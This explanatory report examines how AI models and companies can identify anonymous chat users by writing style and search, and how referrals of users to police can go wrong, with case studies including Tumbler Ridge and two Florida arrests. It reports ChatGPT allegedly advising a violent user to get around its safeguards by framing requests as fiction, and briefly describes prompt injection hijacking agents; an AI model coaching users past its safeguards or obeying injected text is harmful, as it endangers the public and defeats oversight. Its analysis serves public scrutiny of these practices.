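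Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified 47–48% of them. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the high-confidence answers were correct, so a model's stated confidence can be useful, at least for people with a substantial presence on the web. The confidence labels of some other models were much less reliable, and the study did not measure a rate for the general public.

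Sometimes the correct person appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person instead of giving only a general description, so the conversation would be attributed to someone with no connection to it.

A search of real ChatGPT logs was much less successful. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 30 conversations with private content from 1,916 sessions and masked names, email addresses and file paths. They gave the conversations together to an agent with web search, which identified one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the dates of events.

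The researchers could confirm this answer because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 users. The case shows how harmless details from separate chats can together identify someone. Ko and colleagues say that their case studies cannot establish how often this happens.

### Recognising an author from memory

Some models can now name an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them. One of the researchers had co-chaired the conference and could check the names.

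The model also identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Success depended heavily on how much the person had written in public. The model identified the account for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by people with no such activity. This method would probably fail for someone like Heron, who has published nothing, but a web search for the clinic in her chats might still identify her.

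When the researchers gave the model a list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An AI company could supply a similar list if it already suspected, for example, that a chat came from someone at a particular firm.

When Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident in an answer, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, but at that rate, a million chats would produce 3,000 such errors.

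The best-known case is anecdotal. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her as the writer of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Other models often guessed the wrong writer.

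To rule out a leak from her account, Piper used incognito mode, got the same result through the API, and asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer. Such checks are necessary because, in an early trial by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it identified a text that person had written.

Claude did not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people they knew. Given one friend's messages from a private Discord channel, it named two other people from the channel, including Piper. It mistook another friend for a different member of the group. Piper thinks friends pick up one another's turns of phrase. Such an error would be dangerous in an investigation because the wrongly named person would have real ties to the author, which could look like confirmation.

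Piper also found that Claude's explanations for its answers were often nonsense, so a fluent explanation of why a text must be hers added little evidence that she wrote it.

One person's tests, such as Piper's, cannot give a success rate. A commenter on *claude knows who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a thousand people might try such tests every week and only the ten who succeed would report it. The larger study by Desai and colleagues partly answers this objection by showing that recognition is common for prolific writers. It also shows that Piper's experience does not generalize well to people who rarely publish.

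### Protection from proxies and rewriting

Because the AI company can still read what arrives through a proxy, some proxies offer to rewrite prompts before they forward them.

Pham and colleagues tested three defences on their two collections of chats. StyleRemix rewrites text in a more formal style. A scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous AI service, replaces names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and removes emojis and catchphrases. The researchers' own method, PromptEmbAd, adds a passage designed to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else. None substantially reduced the share of users identified, although PromptEmbAd made it harder to group chats by author.

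Rewriting likely doesn't protect users better, according to the researchers, because they count a user as identified if the method links any one conversation correctly, so a defence has to protect every conversation. Rewriting also leaves most of the content in place. A programmer who asks about the same unusual piece of software every week would have to stop mentioning it to avoid being identified by it. A more drastic technique, which replaced text word by word, made the SWE-Chat conversations unintelligible, yet the matching method still identified about 40–50% of known users at a 10% false acceptance rate.

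Rewriting hid writers' identities better in some other settings. When Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase peer reviews from a small private collection, the accuracy of both Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 at identifying the writers fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 16.8% to 10.4%.

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, each already solved by at least one model. Masking names lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 45.9%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, but few users could do that and still get a useful answer about their problem.

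Telling the model not to identify anyone reduced accuracy further, to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the cases where the model withheld a name, that name had already appeared in its search results, where anyone with access to the search records could have read it.

### From a match to an accusation

The researchers worked with public datasets, volunteers' texts and invented interviews, and none of them observed an AI company's investigators at work, so their results cannot show whether companies match anonymous chats to known users or how often such matches are correct. The technical components do exist. Pham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Clio already combines conversation summaries with embeddings, though Clio is a tool for studying general patterns in how people use Claude, rather than for finding one person.

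A company could identify users more reliably than researchers did in these experiments, because it can combine the text with login times, payment records and longer histories. But it may also have to search among hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about similar things, which could make identification less reliable. It is unclear from the published figures which effect is larger.

The studies also set no standard of proof. Researchers often report results at 90% precision because using a common level makes methods easy to compare. If a company sent the police 100 names at that level, about ten would be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which accounts an employee should review, but a match with that chance of error would be hard to defend as the sole basis for a police report.

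People can also use AI to imitate someone else's writing. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45% of the users it knew well and could recognise from real comments, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it was imitating. Investigators would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the text, such as a login from the suspect's home at the time of the chat. Even a correct match to an account would not show who was typing or what they meant.

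## How can an accusation based on chat logs be wrong?

A company can find the right account and still accuse the wrong person, because somebody else may have been using it. The user may also have pasted in text that another person wrote, or written something that sounds dangerous but isn't. Even when an account does belong to a hacker or a propagandist, investigators may blame the wrong group for the operation. These errors call for different checks, since a login record can expose a stolen account but is no help in recognizing that a threat was a line from a novel.

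### Somebody else used the account

Suppose Heron leaves her chatbot open on the clinic's shared computer, and a colleague uses it to ask how to get a controlled sedative without a prescription. The name on the account, the bank card and months of chats about the clinic show that the account is Heron's, but not who typed the question. To learn that, an investigator would have to find out who was at the computer when the question was sent.

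A thief can use someone else's account for weeks. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole API keys for AI services during several break-ins. They used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

Relayed requests can mislead investigators about an account holder even if nobody stole anything. The Next Web reports that some of the requests Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude contained working login details tied to a Russian defence agency. Someone who read only those requests might have suspected the account holder of working for the agency or spying on it. If Anthropic's allegation is right, the text came from a customer who thought they were using Kimi.

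Police made a similar mistake with phone-location data. In December 2018, officers in Avondale, Arizona, arrested a man for murder after Google's records placed a device signed in to his account near the scene. They also had video of a car like his. The New York Times reported in 2019 that he spent nearly a week in jail before police released him. They later arrested his mother's former boyfriend, who sometimes used the car. Both clues concerned the man's possessions, which other people could use, though the clues had seemed to confirm each other.

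Location data can also identify the right person but mislead police about what he was doing. In January 2020, Google told a man in Gainesville, Florida, that police wanted his data. His fitness app had recorded him cycling past a burgled house three times in an hour, on what he said was his usual route. NBC News reported that police withdrew their demand after he hired a lawyer. In December 2023, Google announced that it would move users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, which largely ended its ability to answer such demands.

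A search of chat logs can be much narrower. In 2025, US investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI which account had been used to enter text they already knew about. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, considered false positives highly unlikely because the request covered one specific user, whom other evidence already linked to child-abuse websites. Such a warrant still identifies only an account, not the person who typed the text.

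### The user did not write the text

People often give chatbots text they did not write. If someone sent Heron's clinic a letter threatening to burn it down, she might paste it into a chat and ask whether to call the police. A classifier would detect a detailed threat in her message. A reviewer would probably understand from her question what had happened, but might not if she had pasted the letter alone and explained it in another chat. Translators, lawyers and content moderators handle other people's threats every day, so their chats could be misread in the same way.

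AI agents make it harder to tell who wrote a prompt. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, reading web pages and sending prompts to a model. A person may write one sentence, and the agent may then write the next hundred prompts. All of them would appear under the person's account, and some might contain text from a website the person never opened.

An attacker can hijack a person's AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Anthropic lists prompt injection against OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, among the methods of opportunistic hackers. Login records might not reveal the hijacking, because the agent would still be running on its owner's computer with its owner's credentials. Investigators would need to see which text the person typed and which text the agent picked up elsewhere.

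### The words meant something else

Chatbots receive a lot of violent language from people writing crime novels, playing games or complaining about their boss. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab argues that AI companies usually lack the information needed to pick out the real threats. A clinician assessing a patient considers their psychiatric and criminal history and whether they can get a weapon, as well as what they say, while the company mostly has what the person typed.

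Even a plain statement can be hard to interpret. In September 2025, a 13-year-old in Florida was arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. According to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*, he said he was joking about a classmate who had been bothering him. School monitoring software, not OpenAI, flagged the question, but an AI company's reviewers would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

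Professional work can look suspicious too. Anthropic found a user asking for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives a virus new or stronger abilities, and a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Even if the application described the experiments accurately, a reviewer would still need to know what the institute planned to do with the results.

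Translation can also cause errors. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after a few hours, and Facebook apologised. Translation software is much better now, but slang and sarcasm can still mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the language.

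Human review does not always catch a misreading. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone uploaded them to Google, whose software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account and made a report that led to a police investigation, as Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2022. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not noticed any rash or redness. The reviewers had looked at the same pictures the software flagged and did not know about the appointment.

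Leaving out the model's replies can also change the meaning of a chat. If a user typed "yes, the second one", a reader would need the previous message to know whether he was choosing a weapon or a title for a story. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the chats. The missing replies might help the farmer, for example by showing that ChatGPT had suggested a role-play, but they might also strengthen the case against him.

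### The wrong group gets the blame

An accusation can name the wrong group even when the attack itself is undisputed. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a block of technical data in finished software, and the block in this malware matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the data did not fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had forged it. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

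Chatbot users can easily plant false clues. They can write their prompts in another language, change their computer's time zone or paste in code with someone else's comments. A hostile intelligence service could even submit a forged status report, hoping the AI company would publish it. There is no sign that this happened in the case OpenAI published in February 2026. Keeping up a false identity for months, across payments, working hours and hundreds of chats, would be much harder.

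Investigators can also misread clues that nobody planted. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate registered a web domain that imitated the name of the French national police. Anthropic believes the domain was branding for a shop that sold stolen card details, though it might have looked like preparation for a phishing campaign.

Anthropic's case for linking these criminals to one another is less certain. They appeared to use different tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and aims that they were part of the same operation. Unrelated criminals may also steal login details, copy customer data and demand a ransom. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download free software and use it to reproduce much of an AI-driven attack method. As more people share such tools, similar methods become weaker evidence that criminals belong to the same group.

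Someone could also plant false clues to incriminate a private person. Swatting means making a false report so that armed police raid someone's home. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* raises the possibility that a swatter could pose as the victim and type violent threats into ChatGPT. This attack is hypothetical. The swatter would have to get past human reviewers, but could make the impersonation harder to detect by opening an account in the victim's name and filling it with true details about the victim's life.

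### How rare attackers lead to false referrals

Like false links between chats and accounts, false flags can far outnumber correct ones when real attackers are rare. In an invented example, a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 other people.

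Human reviewers then read every flagged account. They keep 90% of the true flags and clear 99% of the false ones, which leaves about 89 attackers and 1,000 innocent people. If the company refers all of them to the police, only about 8% of the people it refers are attackers. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Attackers referred | Innocent people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
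|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The detector catches only 50% of attackers | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.001% of other users | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Reviewers clear only 90% of false flags | 89 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Reviewers clear 99.9% of false flags | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| There are 1,000 attackers | 891 | 1,000 | 47% |

Catching more attackers hardly improves the share of referrals that are right. If the detector and the reviewers never missed one, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. The share depends much more on how many innocent users the detector and the reviewers both flag. In the original example, they flag 0.01% of 1% of innocent users, or one in a million. Because only one user in ten million is an attacker, the innocent people referred still far outnumber the attackers. For half of the referrals to be right, the two stages could flag no more than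 about one innocent user in 11 million.

The example is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that reviewers clear 99% of the false flags, but text that the software wrongly flagged may also mislead a reviewer who has no other information. It also assumes that the software checks each user only once. If the software checked 100 conversations per user and had a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would flag about 1% of innocent users, or ten million people.

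In another way the example is too pessimistic, because companies also refer people for threats and stalking, which are much more common than planned mass attacks. If 10,000 users were making genuine threats and the other rates stayed the same, about 90% of referrals would be correct. A company's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what it counts as a correct referral.

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals for possible violence between July and September 2026, but this figure does not measure how accurate they were. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the error rate per user would be below one in a million even if every referral had been a mistake. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. To support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer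 who denies the accusation.

### Error rates of classifiers and reviewers

OpenAI describes its automated detection and human review but gives no error rate for either. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover how well its safeguards work, but it has not listed the measures it will include. The most useful would be the share of flags reviewers dismiss and the share of referrals police later find groundless.

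Companies sometimes publish error rates for classifiers that block answers. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers designed to block dangerous weapons requests raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 38 times the false-flag rate in the example above. The comparison is rough because the figure counts refusals instead of users. A company can also accept more errors when the result is an unanswered question than when it is a police visit.

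Very low error rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false flag. The test conversations would have to resemble real ones and include the novels, jokes and pasted letters that the detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

There is better evidence on how well professionals predict violence. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of nearly 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. In the typical study, 41% of the people that violence-assessment tools rated as higher risk later committed a violent offence. The assessors had access to personal histories that an AI company rarely has, and violence was far more common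 in these groups than among chatbot users. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, points out that content reviewers are not clinicians and expects that requiring them to judge threats could produce many false positives.

Predicting self-harm from text is also difficult. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. In one test, a user vaguely mentioned wondering about death, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. If a company made its software more sensitive to such remarks, the software would probably flag more people who really were discussing philosophy.

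Reviewers can also clear someone they should have examined more closely. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's systems flagged a man's account for "mass casualty weapons", and that OpenAI suspended the account but restored it after human review. Months later, according to the lawsuit, police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. Even if the allegations are true, one case does not show how often reviewers make such mistakes.

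The number of flags limits how carefully people can read them. Reviewing the 100,000 false flags in the example at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing chats it had to read. A company with such a backlog can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each case, or flag fewer people and miss more of the dangerous ones.

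### Whether police can correct the errors

Defenders of referrals can reply that a report only starts an inquiry. Police can look for a weapon, check past incidents and speak to the family, which an AI company can't do from a chat log. Before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, as Diab points out. In a Florida stalking case, deputies could compare a man's ChatGPT messages with threatening texts he had sent his former girlfriend, according to The Daily Wire. If officers can make these checks quickly and discreetly, a company might reasonably refer people even if many referrals turn out to be wrong.

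The reply is weaker when police arrest the person first and gather the context afterwards. In April 2026, after an alert from the FBI, the elite French police unit RAID arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized involuntarily after his release from custody. Some people would think the police intervened in time, while others would object that armed officers arrested a man for asking a question.

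An inquiry can also take a long time to establish the relevant facts. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag, and the dispute over the missing replies continued. Police are under the most pressure to act quickly in the cases OpenAI refers, because its threshold for referral is an imminent risk of harm.

A company may keep a user's account closed even after police clear the user. In San Francisco, the investigator obtained the father's Google data with a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime. The father sent the police findings to Google, but it refused to restore his account, which held more than a decade of emails, contacts and family photographs.

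## What has happened when companies reported users to the police, or chose not to?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI has since said it would report the same account today. In 2026, one referral by OpenAI and another by Anthropic led to arrests in Florida.

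### The decision not to report

The future attacker described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

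On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the attack.

The OpenAI employees who worried about this user were right to worry. But since the attack came eight months later, the company's leaders may also have been right that it was not imminent in June 2025, in the ordinary sense of the word. If so, they applied the threshold correctly, and the problem was the threshold itself, which left out people who might become violent months later.

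### The letter to the Canadian government

On 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy explained the decision in a letter to the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that, based on what OpenAI could see when it banned the account, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Planning is a narrower test than risk, because a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan and may have no reason to share one with a chatbot.

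OpenAI had since loosened its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary explained that a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone who wrote about school shootings day after day could now qualify for a referral without naming a school or a date. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

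The official threshold changed less than this suggests, because OpenAI still required an "imminent and credible" risk in April 2026. OpenAI did change what evidence reviewers may accept as meeting that threshold, but it has not published the criteria they use, so outsiders can't tell how much violent writing is enough to meet it.

It is also unclear when the looser criteria took effect. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed some of its criteria before the attack. In that case it could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence and found this one. She mentions no such review in her letter.

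The attacker evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after police announced her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then gave the account to the police. Its existing system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her.

Banning a user without referring them to the police can leave a company knowing less about someone it is worried about. While the first account was open, OpenAI's reviewers could at least see what she wrote there. O'Leary promised that the company would get better at detecting returning users, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violent activity.

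### Could a referral have prevented the attack?

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

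Police already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home. A report from OpenAI would have added that she was also writing about shootings, which might have made the other facts look more urgent. Officers might equally have visited once, found no plan and closed the file months before the attack. OpenAI's decision not to report her deprived police of a chance to act, but nobody can say how likely they were to prevent the attack.

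American courts may have to consider whether OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. Survivors made that claim in 30 lawsuits filed in early September, after victims' families filed seven in April, according to The New York Times (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also reports an allegation that executives were protecting the company's reputation.

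### What the later reports about the chats add

In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it says are conversations between the Tumbler Ridge attacker and ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the chatbot vividly describes how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advises her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian news site The Tyee later ran the article under a line attributed to the chatbot, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it" (Follman, 2026, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*).

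The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman was still seeking answers from OpenAI after publication.

*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later allegation, from a November media report, that ChatGPT explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapons accessories. A 90-page lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman also gives details of the conversations, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. These accounts could all come from one leaked or disclosed file, and they would support one another only if they came from separate copies of the chats.

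Whether OpenAI's June 2025 decision was defensible depends mostly on when the attacker had the worst of these conversations. If she had them on her first account, before the ban, OpenAI's reviewers could have read them, and the decision looks much harder to defend. If she had them later, on the second account, OpenAI failed to find them rather than choosing to ignore them. Joveski places the alleged weapons advice in "the months leading up to" the shooting, which could mean either account but seems to fit the second better.

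If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT's advice about fiction showed a dangerous user how to make her requests look like those of the novelists and role-players whom reviewers have to clear every day. That would be a serious problem for human review, whichever account the advice came from.

Politicians responded quickly to the reports. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a bill already before Parliament (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

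### Other disputes over reporting at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff have disagreed about other accounts too. Wells writes in *Sources*, a Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, that employees raised alarms internally about the company's failures to alert police when users described plans for real violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, before the Tumbler Ridge decision, told reporters that the case exposed the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He was describing a general weakness, and he contrasted self-regulation with a legal duty to report threats.

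These critics all think OpenAI reports too little. Employees who fear it might report too much have had less reason to speak to journalists since the attack, so press coverage may overstate how widely employees share the critics' view.

In the California stalking lawsuit, OpenAI allegedly restored a suspended man's account. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the woman suing says that the safety team reviewed the account the day after the software flagged it. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people the man was targeting. She argues that OpenAI should have warned the people he named. A warning would be an alternative to a police report, but the company would have to find the right person and tell her what a stranger or former partner had typed in private.

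### The Palm Beach County arrest

OpenAI did refer the user in the Florida stalking case in which deputies compared a man's chats with his texts. The fullest account is *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 that draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant. The man, a financial analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself.

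OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office about six days before the arrest on 29 May 2026. Detectives found the same pattern of behaviour in the chats and in screenshots of the man's texts to the woman, and concluded that the threat was credible.

The woman had her own evidence of harassment. She had ended the relationship in March, by phone because she feared his reaction, and he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers after she tried to block him. But he had confirmed to ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats he was making there. The referral told detectives about threats she could not have reported, and they could check it against her texts.

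The man had also told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer later said he owned no guns. If the lawyer is right, the most alarming claim in the chats was false, and OpenAI had no way to know.

It is unclear how quickly OpenAI acted. 박 dates the murder plan to March, while 爱范儿 describes two months of chats that gradually became more violent. If the user set his end-of-month deadline in March, it had passed well before the sheriff heard about him, but if he set it in May, deputies arrested him two days before it. These accounts also don't show how long OpenAI and the FBI each held the chats.

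He spent two days in jail before his release on $100,000 bail, and his employer dismissed him in June. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three charges, which together carried up to 25 years in prison: stalking, threats to kill or injure, and using a communications device to commit a felony. The judge imposed eight years of probation and withheld adjudication, which means the court accepted the plea without formally entering a felony conviction. The man must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, complete a domestic-violence course, and stay away from the woman and from guns. His lawyer called the outcome extremely fair.

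OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. It says OpenAI's automated system reported the man, but leaves out the human reviewers. It also says the report plausibly prevented harm. That is reasonable given how specific the plan was, but the guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened the woman, not that he would have killed her.

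### The Lee County arrest

Four months later, a referral by Anthropic led to an arrest on the other side of Florida. The local station WINK News first reported the arrest on 30 September 2026. According to the arrest report, a woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the time as 5:10 a.m. on 26 September. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun that day.

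*‘You are never truly anonymous’: Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's software flagged a woman's messages to Claude and its reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at her home without incident. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September, four days after the first message, under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. She faces up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

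According to the sheriff, the woman told law enforcement that she uses AI like a "diary". This suggests she wrote the messages herself, although the account comes from the sheriff, whose office was the alleged target. The remark could also help her, because people write things in diaries that they never mean to do or to show anyone. Press accounts don't make clear whether she really had a new gun, which would matter a good deal in judging how dangerous she was.

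Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October. The company judged the threat credible, according to WINK News, as cited in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). It is not clear what account details Anthropic supplied or how investigators used them to find her.

Anthropic's written rule is broader than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, even if the harm is not imminent. Dellinger cites Anthropic's exception for emergencies that may cause imminent harm, but that exception covers requests from governments, and here the company seems to have approached the police first. The case would probably have met either standard, since it involved a threat to attack "right now" and a claim about a new gun.

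### How the cases compare

| Case | What the company had seen | How fast it acted | What the police added or already knew | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) | Several days of gun-violence scenarios, without a plan in OpenAI's view | Ban in June 2025; contact with police only after the attack in February 2026 | Earlier mental-health crises and guns in the home | Used a second account; killed eight people and herself |
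| California stalking lawsuit (OpenAI; allegations) | A "violence list" and named targets | Suspension, then review the next day | An arrest months later, without a referral | Got the account back |
| Palm Beach County (OpenAI) | A named target, a place, a method and a deadline | Unknown; the sheriff had the report about six days before the arrest | Threatening texts and the former girlfriend's account | Guilty plea, eight years' probation, loss of job |
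| Lee County (Anthropic) | A target and a claim about a new gun | At most four days from first message to charge | Her remark about a diary | Felony charge |

Both Florida users stated whom they would attack and how, so OpenAI's older criteria would probably have covered them too. Their cases show that companies can recognise a clear threat, but they are little help in judging the looser criteria, which OpenAI wrote for users who don't spell out a plan. The Tumbler Ridge attacker seems to have been such a user, at least on the account that OpenAI reviewed.

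The Palm Beach referral is better supported than the Lee County one because detectives had texts that the man had sent outside ChatGPT. In Lee County, the published evidence is almost entirely what the woman typed. That might still justify a quick visit by deputies, since it would make little sense to wait six days to investigate a threat of an immediate attack, but it is a weaker basis for concluding that she intended to carry out the attack.

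Users also face consequences before a court rules. The analyst lost his job two months before his plea, and at least one news outlet published the Lee County woman's full name within days of her arrest. An innocent person could suffer the same harm, and dropping the charge later would not undo it.

### Why a few known cases cannot show how often referrals are right

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Lee County conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. The count must include only publicised cases, because OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals for possible violence between July and September. Even if all three cases had been among those referrals, the public would have heard about fewer than 2% of them.

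The publicised cases are also unlikely to be typical. An arrest creates court records and often a statement from the sheriff. If officers question a novelist who was reported by mistake and then leave, usually nobody announces it, and the novelist has little reason to tell a reporter. Suppose three referrals out of 200 become news, all of them arrests. That could easily happen whether 180 of the 200 were justified or only 20 were.

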